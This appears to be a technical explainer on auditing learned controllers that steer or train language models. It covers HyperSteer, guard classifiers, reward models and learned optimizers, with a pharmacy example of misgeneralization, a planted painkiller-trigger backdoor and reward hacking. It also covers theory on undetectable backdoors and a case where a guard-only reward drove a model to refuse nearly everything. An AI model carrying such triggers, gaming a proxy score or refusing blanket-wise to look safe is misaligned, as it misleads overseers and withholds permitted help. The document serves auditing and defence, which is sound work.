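# Auditing the learned controllers that edit other models' behavior

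## What is a learned controller, and what can go wrong in it?

A learned controller is a trained model whose output, called the intervention, changes the behavior or training of another model, called the target model. An intervention can be a vector added to the target's internal computation, a set of weights, a score, a decision to block or allow an answer, or an update to the target's weights during training. Engineers use controllers when retraining the target for every new purpose costs too much, or when nobody can write the needed rule by hand, such as a formula for "helpful".

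Most targets are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for it, called activations. The weights are numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards.

A controller has weights and training data of its own, so it can be wrong in ways that the target is not. Few researchers have audited the controllers that steer language models. They have studied reward models, safety classifiers and trained optimizers far more, and some of that work carries over, because all these systems share a form:

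u = C(s, x, h)

A learned controller can be written as u = C(s, x, h), where C is the controller, s is an instruction, x is the input the target model is working on, h is the target's internal state, and u is the intervention, which software then applies to the target. Many controllers use only one or two of the three inputs. An auditor cares which ones a controller uses, because an unforeseen value of any of them can change u. The auditor also cares what kind of thing u is, because anyone can read a decision to block an answer, but nobody can read a vector of two thousand numbers by eye.

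### HyperSteer, step by step

A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations to change its output. Researchers usually build one vector per behavior from examples of that behavior. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a single network to produce the vector for any instruction. A network that outputs another network's parameters, or a steering vector for it, is called a hypernetwork.

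Suppose a user asks the target to explain how to sort a list of numbers, while the operator's steering instruction asks for C/C++ syntax. The target is a Gemma-2 model from Google with 2 or 9 billion parameters. It starts on the user's prompt, and its activations at layer 20 go to the controller. The controller is a copy of the target with its last layers cut off and some extra parts added; for the smaller target it has almost exactly as many parameters as the target itself. It processes the instruction, and in each of its blocks a cross-attention module (a component that lets one sequence draw information from another) brings in the target's layer-20 activations. The result therefore depends on the question as well as on the instruction. A small network at the end, an MLP, converts the controller's final activation at the last instruction token into the steering vector Δ:

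Δ = MLP(h_last)

The software adds Δ to the target's activations at layer 20, at every token position, and the target carries on from there. With B for the target and ŷ for the steered output:

ŷ = B(x | h ← h + Δ)

During training the target's weights stay frozen. The training set is AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, with about 16,000 steering instructions and 72 user prompts to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the answers that a well-steered model ought to give. The loss is the ordinary one for language models:

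L = CrossEntropy(ŷ, y_label)

The training loss is low when the steered target model assigns high probability to each successive token of the written answer. The gradient passes back through the frozen target to the controller, and training updates only the controller.

Under this loss, any vector that makes the written answer likely is as good as any other, so an auditor has no correct vector to compare with. Sun and colleagues also trained a simpler variant of the controller to reproduce vectors that an older method had already found. This worked about as well and would have given an auditor vectors to check against. The simpler variant reads only the instruction, so it produces one vector per instruction, and an auditor could list them. The full version produces a new vector for each pairing of instruction and prompt, so a complete list is impossible.

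HyperSteer steered slightly less well than a written prompt on instructions absent from its training. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including HyperSteer, on the same two Gemma models. They found no activation-steering method that had a stronger effect than their prompting baseline without also causing more side effects. Steering does let an operator adjust the strength of the effect by scaling a vector up or down, which isn't possible with a sentence.

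A controller's instruction doesn't have to be text. The controller in *VISTA* (2026) borrows HyperSteer's idea but takes a numerical summary of a user's values, inferred from a few survey answers, and turns it into a vector for layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An auditor can't simply read this input, as they could HyperSteer's text instruction.

### The same form in other controllers

Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, trained a controller that sets only the strength of steering. Their method, Weighted Activation Steering, uses one fixed "refusal direction" d, which they computed beforehand by contrasting the target's representations of phrases that open refusals with those of phrases that open helpful answers. The controller reads activations from the last third of the target's layers at the final token of the prompt. It outputs an overall strength a and, for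 each layer l, a weight w_l between 0 and 1. The change at layer l is then

Δh_l = a · w_l · α · d

where α is a constant that they set to 2. The controller reads once per prompt, and its patch then acts at every token of the answer.

Training never runs the steered target. The loss only pushes the strength, a, toward 1 for activations from harmful prompts and toward 0 for activations from benign ones. The layer weights do not appear in the loss, so no gradient reaches the output head that produces them. They change only because that head shares a hidden layer with the strength. Hegazy and colleagues call this indirect supervision and point to structured patterns in the weights. Replacing the weights with a uniform 0.5 reduced refusals on ToxicChat, a benchmark of toxic prompts, from 93.0% to 71.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. The layer weights seem a good place for an auditor to start, because they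 have this much influence on the target but no training objective of their own.

An adapter hypernetwork emits weights. The usual adapter is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small change to a weight matrix W that engineers store separately from the model:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices, so their product contains few free numbers. In Text-to-LoRA, an early system that *PRISP* (2026) summarizes, the hypernetwork takes a written description of a task and returns a pair (A, B) for each layer it adapts. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, did the same for documents. The frozen target reads a document, the controller converts the resulting activations into an adapter, and from then on the target answers questions about the document without having it in the prompt. This controller acts once per document, in less than a second, and the effect lasts until someone removes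 the adapter. Its training loss is

KL( p(y | x, document) ‖ p_adapted(y | x) )

which measures how far the adapted target's answers diverge from those of the same target with the document in front of it. Training thus comes with a standard of comparison that HyperSteer lacks. Other groups have since built adapter hypernetworks for code repositories and for the skills of AI agents, according to *vSFT* (2026), which adds a use where "once" no longer holds: the hypernetwork rewrites an agent's weights repeatedly while a supervisor comments on its work.

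A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) writes as R(x, y) = r. (Some reward models score every step of a chain of reasoning instead of the finished answer.) Developers train the reward model on preferences, typically pairs of answers ranked by people or another AI. They then freeze it and use its scores to train the target, called the policy in this setting. Under the dominant method for training reward models, named after Bradley and Terry, the difference between two scores predicts which answer people would prefer. A single score has no meaning as a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, so an auditor can check whether one answer ranks above another but not whether 3.1 was the right score. A policy trained this way runs without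 the reward model, but the effects of the reward model's mistakes remain in the policy's weights. A reward model can also be used at run time, when the target writes several answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models in this role, with 16 answers to each prompt.

A classifier guard decides whether an input or an output may pass, or whether some other intervention switches on. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the team behind the Qwen language models, describes two versions. One reads a complete prompt or answer together with a written safety policy and returns "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The other labels each token as the target produces it, so that the surrounding software can stop an answer halfway. Both work from the text. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*,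 trained a guard that reads the target's own activations ψ at each token t:

p_t = σ(W·ψ_t + b)

W and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so training averages the output over consecutive tokens, which keeps one odd token from making the text around it score as harmful. Weighted Activation Steering closely resembles this guard because its controller also maps activations to a number that separates harmful prompts from benign ones. Findings about guards of this type should apply to it better than findings about reward models do.

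The learned optimizer is the furthest from steering. When developers train a network, an optimizer converts the gradient, which says how the error would respond to a change in each weight, into an actual change. Adam is the best-known hand-written rule. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, replace such a rule with a small trained network. At every step of the target's training it takes, for each weight p, a set of features computed from the gradients and outputs a proposed change Δp. Fixed arithmetic rescales the proposal, and then

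p_next = p − η·Δp − η·λ·p

where η is a step size that the user chooses and the last term shrinks the weights slightly. The rescaling confines the learned part: it decides the direction of a step while the user decides the length, a setting that VeLO, an earlier and far costlier learned optimizer, handles by itself. As with a reward model, the controller has gone by the time anyone uses the target.

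### Three faults in one controller

In an invented example, a pharmacy runs a chat assistant and steers it with a controller like HyperSteer. Staff write instructions such as "be cautious", and the controller produces a vector for each customer's question.

A model misgeneralizes when it behaves competently on inputs like its training data but wrongly on others, without anyone having planted the wrong behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can arise. Training selects parameters by their score on the training data. If two settings both score well there but disagree elsewhere, which one training selects depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on accidents such as its random starting values. In the pharmacy, every training example of "be cautious" might have concerned medicines, and every cautious answer might have told the customer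 to see a doctor. The rules "be careful" and "recommend a doctor" would then fit the data equally well. If training settles on the second, a customer who asks about a late parcel gets fluent, courteous advice to see a doctor.

The fluency matters because a controller that broke down on parcels would make the assistant talk gibberish, and someone would report it the same day. Shah and colleagues keep the narrower term goal misgeneralization for models that keep their abilities but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In one of their examples, an agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed skillfully, even as its reward kept falling. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the general pattern "competent misgeneralization".

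A backdoor is planted behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present, which can be a word, phrase, topic or condition. Suppose someone with access to the pharmacy controller's training makes it remove the safety warnings whenever a question names one brand of painkiller. The controller behaves like a clean one on every other question, so testing it on questions without that brand name would not reveal the backdoor. Evaluating a backdoor detector requires both the share of triggered cases it catches and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. For one steering backdoor in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), a detector caught all 500 triggered prompts and flagged 2.6% of the harmless ones.

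Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way that does not serve what the score was meant to measure. Suppose the pharmacy trains its controller on marks from a judge model that is supposed to rate caution, but the judge gives higher marks to answers containing "may" and "possibly". The controller finds a vector that puts these words in every sentence. The marks go up, but the answers about dosage are as unreliable as before. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy reward, the one in use, unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. This condition is very hard to meet. Over the set of all randomized policies, a proxy that ranks policies any differently from the true reward meets it only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant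 reward is useless for training.

The parcel case and the "possibly" case need different fixes. In the parcel case, the feedback was right but the examples were too narrow, so wider examples help. In the "possibly" case, the feedback itself was wrong, so more training against the same judge makes the problem worse. A held-out test, which uses cases kept out of the controller's training, can expose the parcel error if some of those cases involve parcels. It will miss the hedging error if the same judge scores the test, because that judge will give the hedging controller a high score.

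### Which model is exploiting which

When one model controls another, either can engage in reward hacking, depending on which is being trained. A target learning under a frozen controller may exploit the controller's errors, while a controller learning to steer a frozen target may exploit the score it is trained on.

The Qwen team produced a clear case of the target exploiting the controller when they used their guard as the only reward in training a small model, Qwen3-4B. The reward was 1 if the guard found an answer safe and 0 otherwise. As judged by a different, larger model, safe responses rose from 47.5% to 99.7%. Refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Scores on mathematics and science questions hardly changed, so an auditor who looked only at safety and exam results would have approved the model. The team had expected this outcome. With a second reward that also favored helpfulness and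 penalized refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3% and the judged safety rate was 86.5%. The first result could happen without the guard misjudging any answer, since refusals are usually safe. The error was using a safety verdict to measure the overall quality of an answer, and training can exploit that kind of omission as readily as an outright mistake by the guard.

The opposite direction requires a controller that learns from a score. HyperSteer learns by imitating written answers, but newer controllers do learn from a score. In *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small network reads the target's activations and selects an internal feature to strengthen, and its reward depends on how the target then performs on a task. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a steering agent tries several interventions from the same point in a task, and training favors those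 that earn a higher final reward than the others and than leaving the target alone. Neither reward depends on how the intervention raised the score. *Control Reinforcement Learning* counts the cases in which steering turns a right answer into a wrong one, but an intervention that earned reward for a bad reason would appear in its results as a success.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) distinguishes satisfying a reward's literal terms from tampering, which is direct interference with the mechanism that computes the reward. A steering controller could tamper if the model whose activations it edits also graded the answers.

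### What an auditor may have to work with

An auditor may only be able to query the controller, or may have its weights, its training data, or a trusted reference model. A vendor might publish the training data but withhold the weights, or the reverse, so these kinds of access don't form a strict order.

An auditor with only query access can send instructions and inputs, but usually sees only the target's answer, not u. In that case, the auditor can't tell a fault in the controller from a fault in the target. The auditor also can't rebuild a steering system around a closed commercial model, because adding a vector requires access to the model's internals, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

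An auditor who has the controller's weights can run it alone, record u for any number of inputs, and trace which words of an input change u most. Anyone can do this with the Qwen team's guards, which were released in three sizes under an open license. If a controller reads the target's internal state, the auditor also needs the target's weights.

An auditor needs to know what a controller was trained on to tell which inputs are unlike its training data. The controller in Weighted Activation Steering was trained on harmful prompts from a dataset collected by Anthropic and benign prompts from Alpaca, a set of instructions. The two datasets differ in style as well as harmfulness, so a controller could separate them partly by style. To test for this, an auditor would try harmless questions written in the style of the Anthropic dataset and harmful ones written in the style of Alpaca. Hegazy and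 colleagues themselves worry about new categories of harm and about subtle benign prompts that their data represents poorly.

A trusted reference model is one whose behavior the auditor has reason to accept as correct. Doc-to-LoRA has one built in, the target with the document in its prompt. For a learned optimizer, a run of the same training job with Adam can serve. For a steering controller, the nearest thing is the unsteered target. Yang and colleagues measure each side effect as the drop from the unsteered model's score on the same prompts. This comparison shows what steering changed, but not whether the controller carried out its instruction properly. Researchers usually use a judge model to assess that, and the judge may not be independent. For HyperSteer, GPT-4o mini both wrote the training answers and graded the results. Sun and colleagues found that training on GPT-4o mini's answers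 gave better results than training on Gemma's own, but they could not rule out that the judge gave higher scores to answers in its own style.

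## Why does a good test of the edited model not clear the controller?

Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 customer questions to the pharmacy's steered assistant, an independent judge grades the answers, and every answer passes. The controller could still have any of the three faults. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A controller is a map from situations to interventions. Each combination of instruction, input and internal state can produce a different intervention, and there are far too many combinations to try.
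2. A test covers a sample of those situations and records what the target did in them.
3. Correct behavior in the sampled situations doesn't guarantee correct behavior in the rest.

HyperSteer easily satisfies the first premise, since its training set alone contains more than a million instruction-prompt pairs. The pharmacy's painkiller backdoor illustrates the third premise.

The first premise fails when the controller emits one fixed intervention. Suppose the pharmacy runs its controller once on "be cautious", saves the vector, and adds that same vector for every customer from then on. The auditor can inspect the whole vector, measure its size, compare it with vectors whose effects are known, and check each morning that it hasn't changed. How the controller would have handled other inputs no longer matters, and a trigger in a customer's question can't set it off because it never reads the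 question. The target still needs testing, because the same vector can affect its answers about dosage and its answers about parcels differently. A fixed adapter needs more checking than a fixed vector, because it is a set of weights and so can contain a trigger of its own.

Weighted Activation Steering falls in between. Its controller varies only the strength of a fixed direction, so a mistake can make the target refuse too much or too little but can't push it in an unknown direction.

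A test of the edited model gives indirect evidence about the controller, even in the situations the test covers. The judge grades only the answer, and the edited model may answer an easy question well despite a bad intervention.

### How much a clean test proves

Say a fault appears on 1 input in 100,000, and the auditor draws n test inputs independently at random. With p for the fault's rate, the chance of seeing it at least once is

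1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.095

So an auditor who runs 10,000 tests has about a 9.5% chance of finding the fault. A 50% chance would take about 69,000 tests, and a 95% chance would take about 300,000.

A combination of ordinary details can trigger a fault this rare. If one request in 100 uses the instruction "be cautious" and one in 1,000 names the painkiller, and the two are unrelated, then one request in 100,000 does both. An auditor who suspected that pairing could find the fault with a single test, but auditors use random testing when they don't know what to suspect.

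The same formula also shows what a clean result does establish. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, looks for the largest p that would still give no failures in n trials 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 10,000 tests produce no failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That limit is thirty times the rate of the fault in the example. If the pharmacy answers a million questions a year, it could still give about 300 bad answers a year. Measuring a rare failure rate takes far more tests than setting an upper limit on it. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million runs.

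The bound applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs. A fault that never shows up in last year's questions may show up daily after the pharmacy starts selling a new product. Inputs from an attacker who knows the trigger aren't random, and neither are those from a policy in training, because optimization pushes the policy toward whatever answers its reward model overrates.

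The bound also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(n·d). The judge used in training never detects the pharmacy's hedging fault, so d is zero and no number of tests with that judge would reveal it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to forecast risk over a much larger number of queries. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model's answer would show a given bad behavior, even if no sampled answer had shown it. They then fitted a straight line to the transformed probabilities of the ten riskiest queries and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse cases. The method assumes that test and deployment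 queries come from the same distribution and that risk rises smoothly toward the worst queries. It would probably miss a trigger that makes the risk jump suddenly, because the ten riskiest queries without the trigger would show no sign of the jump.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using about 65,000 model runs. Ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero at these rates, so it can't distinguish 10^-10 from 10^-20. One of their approaches, importance sampling, draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects the estimate for that bias. Another fits a distribution to the model's activations and estimates the probability from its tail, without needing to find an input that causes the event. Both did better than ordinary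 sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, the models had at most four layers, and the event was always a single output token.

The second approach interests auditors because the main difficulty may be finding the input. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) used no test inputs and instead calculated from the weights how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. The method's advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer. Their networks had random weights, however, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for a trained controller.

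### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For some backdoors, a cleverer test cannot replace a larger one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

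In the black-box case, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and nearly all of cryptography depends on them. Even an auditor who can also query the clean original can't efficiently find an input on which the two classifiers disagree. The construction isn't designed to hide the added machinery from someone who reads the weights, so such a reader might notice it but be unable to trigger it.

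In the white-box case, the auditor also has the weights and the training data. The proof for this case covers two particular kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator. It assumes that certain well-studied problems are hard to solve. For one of the networks, these are the lattice problems behind much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The malicious trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so a review of the data and the training code would find nothing wrong.

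The theorems apply only partly to learned controllers. The black-box theorem directly covers classifier guards. It doesn't address steering controllers, which emit vectors, though there is no obvious reason vectors would be safer. The white-box proof doesn't cover a controller with many trained layers, such as HyperSteer. The theorems also show only that undetectable backdoors can exist. Attackers may well use cruder ones, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned training data are usually detectable. The theorems don't cover misgeneralization or reward hacking, because nobody hides those on purpose.

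*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) both qualifies and extends the white-box result. It reports that in one of the two 2022 constructions the key is of little use, because someone without it can efficiently do better than the key's owner. The paper's own backdoor works in deep networks and gives its owner a large, provable advantage. The owner can find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, so in a guard, a harmful request could score like a harmless one. The weights of tampered and honestly trained networks follow almost the same distribution, so even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The proof requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences. The paper also describes other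 researchers' extension to language models, but it requires even honestly trained models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, which makes it a poor guide to models in use.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a related statistical limit in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. No detector can work against every possible attacker unless the set of possible inputs is very small. A detector therefore has to rely on some assumption about the attack, stated or not. When a vendor reports that a controller passed a backdoor scan, the auditor should ask what kind of backdoor the scan was designed to find.

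### When a defender can win

All these results concern an auditor who has a model and no particular input to suspect. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier job, which is to look at one input as it arrives and decide whether it is the trigger. They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from some class of functions.
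2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, and may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, along with a full description of the function, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best achievable chance of winning is

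max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility: the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

The defender can win by training substitutes for the suspect function. It labels random inputs with that function, trains a new predictor on them, and runs the predictor on the suspicious input. The training sample is small enough that it probably contains no inputs on which f* differs from f, so the predictor learns the normal behavior. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if most of the predictors disagree with the suspect function on it. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch this way because the substitutes are less likely to reproduce them, whereas they are harder to catch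 with random testing.

The guarantee is weak for large controllers. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so with two billion weights the theorem might cover only backdoors that affect fewer than one input in billions. A backdoor that affects 1 input in 100,000 would then be much too common for the theorem to cover, yet 10,000 random tests would probably miss it.

Computing time also matters. An efficient defense exists if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples. But if the class contains all circuits of reasonable size, there is no efficient defense, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (a form of program scrambling) exist. This second result is a worry because large neural networks are so flexible, though Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction.

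The most disputable assumption is that the trigger is chosen at random. Without this assumption the attacker wins too easily, but real attackers choose their triggers, as in the pharmacy example. Misgeneralization involves no attacker, but the defense has another weakness there, because a substitute trained in a similar way may learn the same wrong rule. Christiano and colleagues raise this objection themselves about models that behave well only during training. They put more hope in defenses that examine how a function computes its answer.

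A defender can also skip detection. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which people do without first checking for germs. For example, suppose a program that adds two numbers gives wrong sums for about 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for x + y, the user picks a random number r, asks for x + r and y − r, and has the program add the two results. After several rounds with new random numbers, the user keeps the most common answer. An attacker who has prepared a wrong answer for one particular sum gains nothing, because the program never gets that question. This method is better for the auditor than the game above because it works even when the attacker chooses the input, and the defender needs only query access. However, it requires the correct answers to follow a simple pattern, such as being close to a linear or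 polynomial function of the input. Nobody has shown that good steering vectors depend on instructions in such a simple way. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) addresses how to train a well-behaved classifier in the first place, which this approach leaves open.

The most encouraging reply for auditors concerns backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that because the model has to learn the trigger rule from examples, an attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn this way, and a defender with the weights and as many labeled examples can learn any rule the model did. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a learnable rule and 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models applied the rule with 86–94% accuracy and the defenders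 recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. With a hard rule, neither did better than guessing.

Kaneko proves that a defender who has examples of a trigger can reconstruct its rule. Those examples must come from an incident or from a method that searches for triggers, and the proof does not show that a defender can detect a backdoor without them. It also assumes that the starting weights are clean. HyperSteer's controller starts as a copy of the target model, so the proof applies to it only if nobody has tampered with the target.

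### Where an audit can look

A learned controller leaves evidence in five places, and the three faults don't show up equally well in each.

| Place | Misgeneralization | Backdoor | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gaps, and features that always occur together | Poisoned examples, if the attacker used any | High scores for the wrong feature |
| Controller's weights and activations | Reliance on the wrong part of the input | Sometimes an unusual mechanism | Little by themselves |
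| Interventions | The same intervention where different ones are needed | An odd intervention when the trigger is present | A shared pattern in high-scoring interventions |
| Target's behavior | Errors on unfamiliar inputs, if the test includes them | Errors only if a test contains the trigger | Poor answers, if the judge is independent |
| Later outcomes | Failures when unfamiliar cases arrive | Failures after someone uses the trigger | High scores without the intended benefit |

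The parcel error is easiest to catch in the training data, because the auditor doesn't have to run anything. The examples show the gap, but not which rule the controller learned. Clean data is weak evidence that there is no backdoor, since an attacker can also tamper with the weights or with the random numbers. Records of how the developer built the controller could help more. Christiano and colleagues point out that even their scrambled backdoor would be easy to catch for a defender who had the secret used to build it.

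The theory's one clear success in auditing weights and activations is for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. Christiano and colleagues showed that a defender can catch triggers in these trees by checking whether the input ends up unusually deep in the tree, which takes a single evaluation and no training. But they also give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula with one hidden exception in which every component receives only common combinations of inputs. An auditor who watched for unusual activity would see none, even on the trigger. Reward hacking is even harder to find in weights and activations, because the weights contain no record of what the score was supposed to measure.

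The interventions deserve more attention than they usually get. A steering controller can affect the target only through u, so a complete log of u records all of the controller's influence. In the parcel case, the auditor might find that "be cautious" produces almost the same vector for a late delivery as for a drug interaction. That would be a reason to investigate, but not proof. However, a backdoor appears in the log only after someone has used its trigger.

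Auditors still need to test the target's behavior, because they can't reliably tell whether a vector is harmful from how unusual it looks. The choice of judge matters most for reward hacking, as with the Qwen team's model that learned to refuse almost everything.

Later outcomes, such as whether customers took the right dose, are the only evidence that doesn't depend on somebody's choice of test inputs. But they come after the harm, and they can be hard to trace to the controller. A reward model or learned optimizer is usually gone by then, so the auditor can examine it only if the developer kept a copy and its logs. An incident does give the auditor a real example of the trigger, which no clean test can provide. With the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, an auditor who has one triggered input and the original input it was made from can work out how to trigger the backdoor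 on other inputs.

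## How do learned optimizers behave on training runs unlike those they learned from?

Learned optimizers are the best controllers to study for misgeneralization. Researchers can use the training loss to measure their performance at every step, compare it with Adam's, and have run them on models up to a million times larger than the ones they learned from.

### Two levels of training

Developers train a learned optimizer by having it train other networks, a process called meta-training. In the inner loop, the optimizer trains a target network from random weights for T steps. Write θ for the target's weights, φ for the optimizer's own weights, g for the gradient and s for the optimizer's record of earlier steps. Each inner step is then

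θ_{t+1} = θ_t − U_φ(g_t, s_t)

The outer loop adjusts φ so that these runs go well across a set of tasks. A task is a dataset, a network to train on it and a loss L:

φ* = argmin_φ average over tasks of (1/T) · Σ_t L(θ_t)

*Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) scored a run by its average loss. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) counted only the loss at the last step, so the loss in a VeLO run can level off or even rise for a while, then drop sharply just before the end. A guard that switched to Adam whenever the loss rose would sometimes interrupt a healthy run.

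The outer loop takes a lot of compute. A tiny change in φ can completely change where a long run ends up, so backpropagating through the run gives very noisy gradients. Developers usually make small random changes to φ instead, see which ones lower the loss, and move φ in that direction. For VeLO, each estimate of that direction required complete training runs. The compute required pushes developers toward small networks and short runs.

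Short runs are a poor preparation for long ones because errors accumulate. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, approximate how far the target has strayed from its ideal weights θ* by step m as

θ_m − θ*_m ≈ Σ_{n<m} C_{n,m} · ε_n

where ε_n is the optimizer's error at step n and C_{n,m} describes how that error carries forward to step m. Late steps are therefore the hardest. They also get the least practice, because every run passes through the early steps and only long runs reach the late ones.

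### VeLO and its retest

VeLO, from Google, was by far the largest attempt at a general-purpose learned optimizer. Metz and colleagues meta-trained it for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips), using about 4,000 TPU-months of computing. The tasks included image classifiers, language models and autoencoders, and the sampling favored tasks that ran quickly. VeLO is a hypernetwork. For each of the target model's weight tensors, a recurrent network takes in summary statistics, the training loss and the fraction of the run completed, then outputs the weights of a tiny second network that computes the updates. The user supplies the total number of training steps and doesn't need to tune any hyperparameters.

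Metz and colleagues originally tested VeLO on VeLOdrome, a set of 83 tasks small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. VeLO beat Adam on all of them, even with Adam's learning rate tuned for each task. On about half the tasks, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss, and on 14%, more than sixteen times as many. On over 85% of the tasks, one VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam.

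In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues independently tested VeLO on four workloads from the MLCommons benchmark: a recommendation model (Criteo), reconstruction of MRI scans (FastMRI), image classification (ImageNet) and a graph network for molecules (OGBG). They compared it with Adam and four other hand-written optimizers, which they ran at default settings without tuning. They measured how long each optimizer took to reach a target performance and what loss it reached after a fixed number of steps. Each target was the best median result that any optimizer had achieved three quarters of the way through the budget.

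Adam reached all four training targets within the time limit, whereas VeLO reached only OGBG's. After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss on OGBG, but on ImageNet its loss was more than twice Adam's (0.105 against 0.047). VeLO did better on validation data, which was held out from training, reaching three of the four targets in time while Adam reached one. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this was partly luck, because several of the workloads overfit and VeLO, which takes longer per step, completed fewer steps and in effect stopped early.

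For an auditor, the most useful result is that the total number of steps, the one number a VeLO user has to declare, needs tuning for each problem. Rezk and colleagues first set it to the number of steps that would fit into the time budget, then to 75% of that number. VeLO met the training target on Criteo only at the 75% setting and on OGBG only at the 100% setting. Testing a single value would have hidden this.

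Metz and colleagues describe the VeLOdrome tasks as similar to those used for meta-training, which may partly explain why the earlier results looked so much better. VeLO had not trained on these exact tasks, so VeLOdrome was a proper held-out test, but its results were good evidence only about tasks of that kind. On MLCommons, the original comparison was with Adam alone, and different optimizers win on different workloads. The retest was also small, with four workloads and a few trials of each, but it used default settings for the competing optimizers, which should have favored VeLO.

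### What changed after VeLO

Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained the learned optimizer Celo for 24 hours on one GPU, using just four tasks. In each task, a network with a single hidden layer of 32 units classifies images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. They tested Celo on 17 tasks from VeLOdrome. For each run, they divided the final loss of the best tuned Adam run by Celo's final loss, so a score above 1 means Celo did better. Celo's average score was 1.20.

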